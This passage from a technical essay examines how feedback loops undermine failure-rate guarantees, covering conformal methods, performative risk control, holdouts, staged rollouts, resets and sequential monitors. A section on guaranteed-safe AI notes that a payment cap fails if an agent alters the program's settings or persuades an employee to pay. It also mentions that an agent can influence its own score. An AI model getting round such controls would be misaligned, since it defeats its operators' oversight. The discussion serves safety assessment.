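| 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.01 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0101 | 0.001 |
| 0.00001 | 0.01001 | 0.0001 |

Total variation is a better measure than R when failures are common, but a poor one when they are rare. A δ of 0.01 lets 1% of all use move from demands that the system handles to demands on which it fails. If the failing demands made up 0.0001 of use in testing, they could become 101 times as common without breaking the limit. A cap on R prevents such a large increase. In the first section's example, type-B demands rose from 1% to 20% of use. The total variation distance was 0.19, which allows a PFD of 0.19, while R was 20, which allows a PFD of 0.002, the true figure.

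The ratio bound fails when the system produces demands that had zero probability in the test, because no finite R covers them. If such demands make up a share η of use, the PFD is at most η plus R times the tested PFD. With a tested PFD of 0.0001, an R of 10 and an η of 0.001, the limit is 0.002, and half of it comes from these demands.

Both formulas also assume that the system's chance of failing on each demand stays the same. If the correct answer to a demand may change, an engineer can define the profile over pairs of demands and correct answers, but the limits must then cover changes in the answers too. Small monthly changes can also add up over a year. If the profile moves by up to 0.001 a month, δ may reach 0.012, and if demands become up to 1.2 times as likely each month, R may reach 8.9.

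The number of test demands needed grows in proportion to R. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), the safety assessment of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station used a target PFD of 0.0001 for its protection system. Meeting that target at 99% confidence takes 46,000 failure-free demands, or about 460,000 if R is 10. A tester who knows the ratio for every demand, not just the maximum, can weight each result by its ratio and estimate the PFD in use directly. But according to *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026), large ratios may require more data, and cutting them off generally biases the estimate. In the type-B example, 300 of the 30,000 test demands would carry a fifth of the total weight.

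It is harder to know δ or R before deployment. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) derives a δ from the workings of a simple loan market. A bank lends to applicants whose score, between 0 and 1, is above a cut-off, and getting a loan changes an applicant's chance of repaying by λ. Moving the cut-off affects only applicants with scores between the old value and the new one, so the profile moves by at most λB times the distance the cut-off moves, where B is the highest density of applicants at any score. If λ is 0.2 and B is 3, moving the cut-off by 0.05 changes the profile by at most 0.03. The derivation assumes that scores stay fixed, so it would fail if applicants learned to push their scores just above the cut-off.

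### Staying close to a system with a known record

An agent's designers can sometimes enforce a limit they couldn't have measured. In *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026), an agent has an old policy with acceptable risk and a new one that may give better results. Nobody knows how the world will respond to a given action, but the designers can calculate how likely each policy is to take it. They cap the new policy's probability for every action at β times the old policy's, then rescale so the probabilities add up to one.

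Suppose the old version of a billing assistant replies to 98% of customers, escalates 1.9% and refunds 0.1%, while the new version would reply to 70%, escalate 10% and refund 20%. With β at 10, the cap reduces refunds from 20% to 1%, and rescaling the probabilities to sum to 100% raises refunds to 1.2%. If half of all refunds are mistakes and the other actions are harmless, the failure rate is 0.05% for the old version, 10% for the new one and 0.6% for the capped one. The capped version can't take any action that the old version never takes, because the cap on that action is zero.

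To choose β, Prinster and colleagues start from a value close to the old policy and raise it step by step. At each value they estimate the risk by reweighting the old policy's records, adding an imaginary next case with the worst possible loss. They stop at the last value before the estimate exceeds the user's tolerance, α. Choosing the best-looking candidate from the whole range would favour those whose risk the data happened to underestimate. The resulting average loss is at most

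α + max(α, B − α) · ε

B is the largest possible loss, and ε measures the relative change in the chosen β if one calibration record were different. With α at 0.05, B at 1 and ε at 0.01, the limit is about 0.06.

The theorem applies to exact weights, which take too much computation, so the experiments used approximations. The tolerances were also far looser than those in safety engineering. In a constrained sequence-design task, more than 80% of the uncontrolled agent's proposals eventually broke the constraints, and tolerances above 60% gave the best results. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the imaginary failure alone would need a weight below 0.0001. If the cap lets some action become ten times as likely, meeting this requirement takes about 100,000 past cases without a failure.

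Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, limit the chance that the deployed policy's risk exceeds the tolerance, instead of its average risk. They add a margin to every candidate policy's estimated risk, large enough to cover the worst underestimate among them. The guarantee is asymptotic (it holds in the limit of many rounds) and requires a fallback policy that the designers know to be safe. It applies to one round at a time, so with an allowed chance of 5%, about five rounds in 100 could exceed the tolerance.

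Both methods assume that the situations the agent faces always come from the same distribution. This assumption would fail for the billing assistant if customers heard about the refunds and more of them asked for one. Capping the agent's actions limits only the first step of this feedback, which is the actions themselves.

### Loosening a threshold in small steps

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, allow the population to react. Their example is a lender that approves low-risk applications automatically and sends the rest to human reviewers. The loss is the share of applicants whom the program approves and who then fall seriously behind on payments. The lender begins with the strictest threshold, at which the program approves nobody, and repeats four steps:

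1. Use the current threshold λ_t and collect fresh data.
2. Estimate from those data what the loss would be at each looser threshold λ.
3. Add a margin for sampling error and a margin τ(λ_t − λ) for the population's reaction.
4. Move to the loosest threshold at which the total is still within the tolerance α.

The process ends when a step becomes smaller than a preset minimum. Suppose the tolerance is 5% and the lender is considering a move from 0.8 to 0.7. The loss estimated from the data is 1.9%. With 10,000 applications, ten planned rounds and 90% confidence overall, a standard inequality gives a sampling margin of 1.6 points. If τ is 0.15, the margin for the reaction is 1.5 points. The total is 5%, so the lender can move.

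The guarantee requires τ to be at least γ, the most that the distribution of losses can change per unit of threshold. If it is, every threshold used along the way keeps the loss within the tolerance, with the chosen confidence, and the final one isn't needlessly strict. In a simulation with public credit data and an assumed formula for applicants' behaviour, γ was at most 1.38. The method kept the loss under its 30% tolerance for every τ above that. It also did so for some smaller values, because the theorem allows for the worst reaction possible under γ.

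A real lender would have to guess γ from knowledge of its market. The margin for the reaction is also additive, which is again a problem when failures are rare. If γ were 1.38 and the tolerance 0.0001, no step could exceed 0.00007 even if the lender knew the current loss exactly, and moving the threshold across its whole range would take about 14,000 releases. The steps could be larger only if the loss reacted much less to the threshold. The theorem also assumes that the population responds only to the current threshold, so it doesn't cover environments with memory, which adjust slowly.

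### Ranges calibrated at a stable model

Conformal prediction turns a forecast into a range that contains the true value with a stated probability. If the repair company sets aside 99 past jobs and the 90th-smallest forecasting error is 0.41 hours, a range of 0.41 hours either side of the next forecast has a 90% chance of containing the job's true length. The guarantee holds for any forecasting model if the new job and the old ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely.

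A system that changes its own data breaks that condition. In *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026), a fixed model predicted the results of a robot's movements, giving ranges meant to contain the true result 90% of the time. As the movements departed further from those in the calibration data, the share of ranges containing the true result fell from 90.2% to 55.0%. Reweighting the data recovered 35.9 percentage points under a strong shift, but it widened the ranges and reduced the effective sample size. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues proved in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) that a valid version of the method exists for data from any distribution, though they call the most general version exceedingly impractical to compute.

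Mahrous and Di Pietro ask what happens when developers calibrate near a performatively stable model. Let L be the most that the data can change, in total variation, per unit of distance between models. If the model in use is within ε of the stable one and developers calibrate on fresh data from its own deployment, the ranges will contain the truth at the stable model with probability at least

1 − α − Lε

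Here α is the intended miss rate. With α at 10%, L at 0.5 and ε at 0.02, the probability is at least 89%.

Getting that close to the stable model takes many more observations as L grows. Two populations whose repayment rates differ by a small amount d under every model can have stable models that are d/(1 − L) apart, so developers need a more precise estimate to tell which stable model they are approaching. The number of observations needed grows as 1/(1 − L)², so it is 4 times as large at L = 0.5 as it is without feedback, and 100 times as large at L = 0.9. A line fitted to simulation results gives about 200 observations without feedback and 1,300 at L = 0.7.

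At L = 1 or above, no procedure can guarantee useful ranges for every such population. One population might always repay slightly more often than forecast, up to a maximum of 99%, while another always repays slightly less often, down to 1%. The two look almost alike under any given forecast, and for any amount of data, a small enough difference will go undetected. But their stable forecasts are 99% and 1%, so the only range that is safe for both includes both repayment and default. Developers may still get useful ranges for a particular population, because the result only rules out a guarantee that covers all of them. The value of L also depends on how developers measure the distance between models. Doubling all distances halves L, so a figure below 1 is hard to interpret unless the distance measure is also reported.

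### An average error rate for any sequence of data

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop every assumption about where the data come from. Their method adjusts the width of its ranges after each outcome. Let α be the intended miss rate and α_t the working rate used to set the range at step t. After each step,

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

where err_t is 1 if the range missed the true value and 0 if it contained it, and γ is now the size of the adjustment. Gibbs and Candès use a γ of 0.005. With α at 10%, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.0045, so the next range is wider, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. The changes cancel if one range in ten misses.

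The working rate can't drift far. Once it falls below 0, the range includes every possible value, so the next outcome is a hit and the rate rises. Once it exceeds 1, the range is empty and the next outcome is a miss. The rate therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Since it also equals its starting value plus γ times the running total of α − err_t, that total has a limit too, and after T steps

|average miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (Tγ)

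For the settings above, the right-hand side is 181/T. After 1,000 steps, the bound guarantees only that the miss rate is at most about 28%. After 10,000, it guarantees a rate between about 8.2% and 11.8%. The argument uses no probabilities, so the bound, like a no-regret guarantee, still holds if each range influences the next outcome.

The method is less useful for rare failures. If the target is 0.0001 and γ is 0.005, the bound allows about 201 misses beyond the expected number, so it takes two million steps to guarantee a rate below 0.0002. Raising γ to 1 cuts the allowance to two misses, but a single miss then lowers the working rate by almost 1, and the range includes every possible value for about the next 10,000 steps.

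An average over a long period can also hide clusters of failures. Gibbs and Candès forecast ranges for the volatility of shares, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae's in 2008, and their two-year average miss rates stayed as close to 10% as independent errors would. The rates for a method that didn't adapt strayed far from 10%. But if every range failed for a whole month, a two-year average would rise only from 10% to about 14%. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) describes a successor that provides bounds for shorter periods without needing to know the size of the shift in advance.

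### Correct averages from useless answers

The repair company could meet its 10% target exactly, without looking at any data, by answering "any length of time" for nine jobs in ten and giving an empty range for the tenth. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) and *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) both describe such methods to show that the right miss rate alone proves little. A bank could stay in the green zone the same way, by reporting an unlimited VaR on 99 days out of 100 and a VaR of zero on the other. It would have at most three exceptions in 250 days, but its reports would give no information about its risk. Requiring low regret as well as the right miss rate rules out these tricks.

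Asking for a guarantee on each case doesn't solve the problem. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) explains that when data can change arbitrarily, the usual guarantee for the next case is impossible, and only a guarantee on the average over time can be given. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that even with independent data from a fixed distribution, a method that guarantees coverage for each individual input, whatever the distribution, must give ranges of infinite average length when the inputs vary continuously.

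Enforcing the average can also make individual answers worse. Suppose a method has a true 10% chance of missing on each of a million independent cases. Its total number of misses has a standard deviation of 300, so more than half the time the total would differ from 100,000 by more than the 181 that Gibbs and Candès allow. Their method stays inside that limit by making some ranges too wide and others too narrow, even when nothing is changing. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) shows that if the allowed deviation in the total grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of cases, some method can meet the limit on every sequence and still do about as well on independent data as ordinary conformal prediction, but any tighter limit adds errors.

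The update also requires checking whether each range contained the true value. A legged robot learns the terrain by walking over it, as *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023) points out, but a hospital that treats a patient after a warning never learns whether the warning was right. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) applies a similar idea to language models that may decline to answer. Its guarantee covers only the feedback the model receives, and that feedback may be wrong.

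To turn a guarantee about ranges into one about actions, the robot paper assumes that the robot has a mode cautious enough that, after enough steps in it, the average error rate is below the target. This excludes a robot that has fallen and can't stand up again. More generally, the method makes up for early errors with later caution, so it doesn't help if the first error ends the run.

### Proofs that cover every allowed behaviour

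An engineer who can't accept even one failure can try to prove that none will happen. The usual tool is an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every possible step preserves. Let I be the set of states that meet the condition. The proof must show that for every state s in I, and for everything w that the environment might do,

next(s, w) is also in I

where next(s, w) is the state after the system has responded. If no state in I is a failure, the system never fails, no matter how likely each w is.

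For the pump controller in the first section, the inflow is at most 40 litres a second and the valve closes within two seconds. Suppose the tank holds 1,000 litres, and the controller reads the level every second and closes the valve at 850 litres. In the worst case, one reading is just below 850 and the next is 890. The valve then lets in another 80 litres as it closes, so the level peaks at 970. The invariant is that the level never exceeds 890 litres before the closing command, 930 one second after it, or 970 at any later time. This holds however often heavy inflow occurs, so a change of profile within these limits can't invalidate it.

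The proof still depends on its model of the environment. If the valve wears until it takes four seconds to close, the level can reach 1,050 litres. To account for wear, the engineer could assume that each closure adds at most 0.001 seconds to the closing time. The tank can tolerate 2.75 seconds, so the proof then covers the first 750 closures, and the operator must replace the valve by then. A controller that switches 100 times a day would reach that point in about a week. The engineer could instead assume four seconds from the start and close the valve at 790 litres, which leaves some of the tank unused but allows for more wear.

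Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose extending this approach to advanced AI. Their systems would have a world model that describes how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines acceptable effects, and a verifier that checks a proof or a bound on the probability of a violation. They require the world model to cover all future effects of the AI and its environment that matter to the specification and, where feasible, to overestimate them. They argue that tests alone can't support strong long-term guarantees, partly because using powerful AI will probably create new situations. In one of their examples, an autonomous car drives a million miles safely, but human drivers then get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them.

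Some guarantees of this type are achievable because the specification is simple. Suppose an agent can make payments only through a separate program that allows at most ten payments a day of up to $100 each. The agent then can't spend more than $1,000 a day, whatever it has learned and however its inputs have changed. The proof doesn't require a model of the agent's reasoning, but it assumes the payment program is the only way to spend money. That assumption would be false if the agent could change the program's settings or persuade an employee to pay an invoice.

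Tegmark and Omohundro reply to several common objections in *Provably safe systems* (2023). One is that nobody could prove anything about such complex systems. They answer that a powerful AI could find the proof and a program of a few hundred lines could check it. Another is that nobody can define "don't harm humans" formally. They answer that simpler specifications, for example in cybersecurity, would already bring large gains. These answers address the proof and the specification, but checking a proof does not show whether its physical assumptions are true, such as that a valve closes in two seconds.

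The world model is then the weak point, especially for an agent that deals with people. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists verifiable models of how AI systems affect their environment as a research goal and describes them as still challenging to construct. A model of a tank needs an inflow limit and a closing time, but a model of an office would need limits on what every employee might do after reading the agent's emails. If those limits were conservative, the agent would soon not be allowed to send any emails. If an engineer thinks there is a 1% chance that the model omits something that could cause a failure, the proof alone can't support a claim that the probability of failure is below 1%.

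## Measuring and monitoring failure while the system is in use

A model of the environment can leave out something important, and its builders may find out only once the system is running. Developers then have to learn from the system's use whether it is changing the conditions it operates in, and whether a failure rate measured earlier still holds.

### Random holdouts

In a random holdout, a company withholds the system's output in a randomly chosen share of cases and compares those cases with the rest. For the support assistant whose failures bring customers back with harder follow-up questions, the company could have the assistant draft an answer to every question but send a random group of customers answers from human staff instead. Reviewers then grade the assistant's drafts for both groups. If the drafts fail on 1% of questions in the holdout group and 2% in the other, and chance can't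 explain the gap, the assistant's answers have made later questions harder. A hospital could make the same comparison by running a warning model silently in some wards.

The number of questions needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The company needs about 2,300 questions per group to detect a doubling from 1% to 2%, and about 235,000 to detect a doubling from 0.01% to 0.02%.

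The company should randomise customers rather than questions, so that a follow-up prompted by a bad answer stays in the same group as that answer. Answers to the same customer also tend to succeed or fail together, which increases the sample needed. With five questions per customer and a correlation of 0.1 between their outcomes, the company needs 1.4 times as many questions as it would if the outcomes were independent, or about 3,200 per group.

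When the output is valuable, a holdout leaves some people worse off, because some patients get no warning and some customers wait for staff. A smaller holdout affects a smaller share of people but needs more data in total. If the company withholds the assistant from 5% of customers, it needs about 860 questions from them but about 17,000 in total. Another option is to vary the output slightly instead of withholding it. Thumbtack, an online marketplace for local professionals, wanted to know how much a high position in its search results helps a professional. *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (2022) explains that showing results in random order would have hurt customers and perhaps the company's reputation, so Thumbtack instead swapped one randomly chosen pair of neighbouring results.

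A holdout gives the wrong answer if the two groups affect each other, which statisticians call interference or contamination. Suppose 1% of drivers arrive late when nobody uses a navigation app. The app sends its users down side roads and causes jams that delay everybody, so the share of late drivers rises in proportion to the share who use the app, reaching 2% if everyone does. If half of drivers use it, 1.5% of users and 1.5% of non-users arrive late, and the comparison shows no effect. The company could randomise whole towns instead of individual drivers, but then 20 towns provide only about 20 independent results, however many drivers live there.

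### Measuring a platform's influence

The same kind of experiment can measure how strongly a platform shapes what it later observes. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a firm's performative power as

P = max over f of the average, over participants u, of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here z(u) is the data that participant u produces now, z_f(u) is what u would produce if the firm took action f instead, and dist measures how far apart they are. Since P is the maximum over all the firm's possible actions, the measured effect of any one action is a lower bound on P.

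Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, applied this to online search without the search companies' help. They wrote a browser extension that rearranged results on Google and Bing before the page appeared, choosing an arrangement at random for each new query. Over five months, 85 participants produced about 57,000 clicks, almost all on Google. Participants clicked on Google's top result 43% of the time when it stayed in place and 24% of the time when the extension moved it down one place. Moving it down two places cut its clicks by more than half. On pages with a Google shopping box, moving the result down one place and showing advertisements and the box above it together cut its clicks by 66%.

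Whichever search result came first received the most clicks. If a search engine's ranking were judged by whether people clicked on the top result, the clicks would therefore support several different rankings, because each ranking would have caused the clicks used to judge it.

The experiment shows that clicks are endogenous, but it gives only a lower bound on the previous section's δ, which has to be an upper limit on how far the profile can move. Moving the top result down two places changed its click probability by 0.27, so δ is at least 0.27 for a search engine that might make that change. A more drastic rearrangement might move the profile much further. Even an experiment that found no effect wouldn't show that δ is small, because another action might have a large effect.

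The method also assumes that the arrangement of one search doesn't affect what the person does in later searches. That rules out slow feedback, such as users losing trust in the top result. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues kept their changes small partly to protect this assumption. They report that a Bing experiment in a European Commission investigation had to stop after a week because users were sensitive to the loss of quality. Their own participants were people they knew or had contacted directly, so the exact percentages may differ for the general public.

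### Staged release

Companies often release a change in stages, for example to 1%, 10% and then 50% of traffic. This limits the damage if something goes wrong, but the failure rate at an early stage may be a poor guide to the rate at full scale.

Suppose an agent books appointments in a clinic's shared calendar and gets 1% of bookings wrong for reasons unrelated to earlier errors. Each wrong entry affects 0.9 later bookings on average. When staff make an affected booking, they notice the mistake and work around it, but the agent doesn't notice and makes another wrong entry. If the agent makes a share s of all bookings, each of its failures leads to an average of 0.9s more. Those failures cause others in turn, so its total failure rate is 1% / (1 − 0.9s).

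| Agent's share of bookings | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01% |
| 10% | 1.10% |
| 50% | 1.82% |
| 100% | 10% |

The effect is almost invisible at the 1% stage. To distinguish a failure rate of 1.01% from 1%, the clinic would need about 19 million bookings in each of two groups, and it would still know only the rate at that scale. A straight line through the rates at 10% and 50% predicts a failure rate of 2.7% at full release, about a quarter of the true rate. To predict the rate at full release correctly, the clinic would need to know how failures spread.

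The stages of a rollout can help to choose between competing models of interference. *Modeling Interference Using Experiment Roll-out* (Boyarsky, Namkoong and Pouget-Abadie, 2023) compares models by how well they explain the changes between stages. For the clinic, a straight line through the first two stages predicts 1.5% at the 50% stage, while the formula predicts the 1.82% the clinic would see. A model that fits up to the 50% stage can still be wrong beyond it, for instance if the staff who used to correct the calendar leave once the agent does most of the work.

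The measured difference between treated and untreated users can also change as a release reaches more people. *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from LinkedIn in which the measured benefit of a change shrank as more users received it. These users were competing in a marketplace, where an improvement helps less once competitors have it too. In social networks, the measured effect often grows instead, because people comment more when their friends do.

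Han and colleagues developed a test for this that needs no model of how users affect each other:

1. Take users whose own treatment stayed the same between two stages.
2. Measure whether their outcomes changed more when more of their competitors or friends received the change.
3. Shuffle the treatment records of the other users many times, and count how often a link at least as strong appears by chance.

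If the engineers are wrong about which other users matter, the test is more likely to miss interference but no more likely to raise a false alarm. The test can detect interference but doesn't measure how large it will be at full release.

Each stage also has to last long enough for the surroundings to react.

### Resets and bounded tasks

Complete resets avoid the problem of scale. When every task starts from the same restored state s₀ and ends after a fixed limit, the per-task probability of failure on demand (PFD) is well defined as Σ P(x) · F(x, s₀), where P(x) is the probability of task x and F(x, s₀) is the probability that the system fails on it from that state. Context swapping would not be enough, because it only moves each program's effects to another copy.

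Engineers have to restore more than the program's own memory:

| What to restore | What may carry over |
|---|---|
| Memory | Conversation history, saved notes, cached answers, updated model parameters |
| Files | Code, databases, documents and temporary files that the system edited |
| Accounts | Balances, permissions, usage limits, sent messages, open orders |
| Shared services | Queues, search indexes and other agents' messages |
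| Other people's expectations | Trust, complaints, habits, knowledge of what the system will agree to |

Software can easily restore the system's memory and files. Accounts and shared services usually need test copies, which may behave differently from the real ones. Nobody can reset what people have come to expect of the system. After a coding agent has made 200 good changes, colleagues may check its work less carefully, which would make its next mistake more likely to reach customers even if every file had been restored.

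Engineers can check whether a reset between tasks works by running the same tasks in different random orders. If a task fails more often when it comes late in the sequence, something is carrying over from earlier tasks. The check misses anything that also carries over between runs of the whole sequence. Resets also remove things users want, such as an assistant's memory of their previous requests.

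### Checking the count at any time

If a system can't be reset, its operators can still check whether it fails more often than they predicted. Before each step t, they state the chance of failure p_t given everything known so far, including the conditions the system has created. They then compare the number of failures with the sum of the p_t.

Comparing predicted failure probabilities with outcomes works even when the system's past actions affect its present conditions, because each prediction comes before its outcome. If the predicted probabilities p_t are right, the outcome (1 for a failure, 0 for a success) minus p_t has an expected value of zero given the past, whatever produced the present conditions. The running total of these differences is then a martingale, as in Farina and Perdomo's proof.

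The operators also need to know when an excess is too large. An ordinary test at the 5% level is valid for one check at a time chosen in advance. Repeating it at ten evenly spaced points raises the chance of a false alarm to about 19%. Zhao also notes that continuous monitoring needs rules that account for repeated decisions.

One such rule treats monitoring as a series of bets against the predictions. The monitor starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the true chance of failure is some higher value q_t. After a failure the capital is multiplied by q_t/p_t, and after a success by (1 − q_t)/(1 − p_t). If p_t is right, the average multiplier is

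p_t · (q_t/p_t) + (1 − p_t) · (1 − q_t)/(1 − p_t) = 1

The bets are therefore fair. Suppose the monitor stops as soon as its capital reaches 20, which happens with probability r. Its average capital is at least 20r, but fair bets keep the average at 1, so r is at most 1/20. This result, known as Ville's inequality, holds however often the operators check.

The scheduler has a predicted failure chance of 0.0001 per step when the servers are calm and 0.01 when they are strained. The monitor bets that the true chances are twice as high. After step 2,000, an update raises the chance of failure on strained servers to 0.04. All the failures below happen on strained servers.

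| Steps | Calm / strained steps | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Capital at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 900 / 100 | 1.09 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 1,001–2,000 | 600 / 400 | 4.06 | 4 | 0.18 |
| 2,001–3,000 | 700 / 300 | 3.07 | 12 | 37 |

Failures rose from 1 in the first thousand steps to 4 in the second, but the capital fell because the predictions already allowed for more strained steps. The scheduler was performing as predicted in worse conditions. To find out whether the scheduler is creating those conditions, operators should watch the predicted number of failures, which also rose about fourfold. In the last thousand steps, the scheduler failed more often than predicted for the conditions it met, and the capital passed 20.

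A long period with few failures delays the alarm if the failure rate later rises. Suppose the predicted rate is a constant 1% and the monitor bets on 2%. If the true rate is 2% from the start, the alarm comes after about 800 demands on average. If the true rate is 1% for the first 10,000 demands and then doubles, the monitor's capital has shrunk so much by then that the alarm takes about another 8,700 demands. To shorten this delay, the operators could start a new monitor every month and raise the alarm threshold from 20 to 240, which would keep the chance of a false alarm over twelve months to at most 5%.

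An increase in the failure rate also takes longer to detect when failures are rare. With a predicted rate of 0.01%, the monitor needs nearly 80,000 demands on average to detect a doubling. The monitor also depends on operators recognising failures soon after they happen, which is hard when treatment hides the outcome or an agent can influence its own score. For a previously unseen kind of demand, the operators have no basis for estimating p_t.

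### Carrying old evidence forward cautiously

Assessors usually start with some evidence, such as design reviews, simulations or the record of an earlier version. Bayesian inference can combine this evidence with test results, but it normally requires a complete probability distribution for the probability of failure on demand, which few assessors could justify. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a few statements that the assessor can defend. It gives the lowest confidence that results from any distribution consistent with those statements.

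Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, developed a version for autonomous vehicles that can also apply to independent demands. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a system meets its design goal, a PFD of 0.0001, and needs to be 95% confident that the PFD is at most 0.001. After n demands without a failure, the lowest possible confidence is

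0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ)

Confidence reaches 95% after 830 demands, compared with 2,995 in the standard calculation. If the assessor were only 10% confident in the design beforehand, it would take about 5,700. No number of successes can support a PFD below the design goal, because the assessor has said nothing about smaller values.

The method also covers a new version of the system or a move to a new site. The assessor states how confident they are that the new PFD is no worse than the old one. If the old version in this example has passed its 830 demands and the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further tests. If they are 99% confident, it needs 242 demands without a failure, and if they are 80% confident, about 2,190.

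A longer record for the old version can even raise the requirement for the new one. If the old version had passed 10,000 demands, an assessor with 80% confidence would need the new one to pass about 2,990. This is because the worst case consistent with the assessor's statements is that the old version was almost perfect and the new one isn't, and each success of the old version makes that case more plausible. For a system that changes its own future inputs, "no worse" must also cover its effect on its surroundings. The scheduler upgrade that failed half as often in each state but strained the servers more often would not have met that standard.

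These calculations assume independent demands. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* shows how a small doubt about independence changes the result. Its statistical model has two parameters, the probability of failure on demand (PFD) and the chance that one failure follows another. In the extreme case, a system either succeeds on every demand or fails on every demand, so a system with a PFD of 0.001 has a 99.9% chance of passing a test of any length.

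In a simplified example, an assessor gives a 90% probability to a PFD (probability of failure on demand) of 0.0001 and 10% to a PFD of 0.001. In the right-hand column, a tenth of that 10% goes to the extreme case where demands succeed or fail together.

| Demands without a failure | Confidence in 0.0001 if demands are certainly independent | Confidence with a 1% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 95.0% |
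| 5,000 | 99.9% | 98.1% |
| 30,000 | over 99.9% | 82% |
| 50,000 | over 99.9% | 38% |

At first, a run without failures raises confidence in the system. But after 30,000 demands, even a system with a PFD of 0.0001 would probably have failed at least once if its demands were independent, so a perfect record starts to look more like that of a system that has stayed in easy conditions. A single isolated failure among the 30,000 demands would rule out the extreme case and bring the confidence back above 99.9%. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, similarly find that a record with some failures can sometimes justify more confidence than a perfect one.

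Confidence falls steeply partly because the assessor has ruled out a PFD of zero. If the assessor assigned 10 of the 90 percentage points to zero instead, confidence would level off at about 91%, because a system that never fails would also have a perfect record.

### When a claim should lapse

Zhao recommends that every reliability claim carry a review date and a list of changes that require an earlier reassessment, such as changes to the model, its users or the way people judge its answers. Feedback adds further reasons to withdraw a claim until new tests support it:

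- The system's share of traffic goes beyond the largest share at which anyone measured its failure rate.
- A monitor raises an alarm, or the predicted failures rise above the level that the claim allows.
- The system gets a new permission or tool, or other automated systems that it deals with change.
- A reset no longer restores everything that affects the next task.
- Demands appear that the tests did not include, in numbers that could affect the rate.

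A limit on how fast the operational profile drifts can be used to set the review date. Suppose the requirement is a PFD of at most 1%, tests support a PFD of at most 0.5%, and the profile can move by up to 0.1 percentage points a month in total variation. The tests then support the claim that the system meets the requirement for only five months, even if nobody has noticed a change.

European law will require some developers to deal with feedback, but it does not set a failure rate. Under Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on sale or into service must remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. They must also take suitable measures against any such feedback loops. The article also requires developers to state the accuracy of every high-risk system in its instructions for use. These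 duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.
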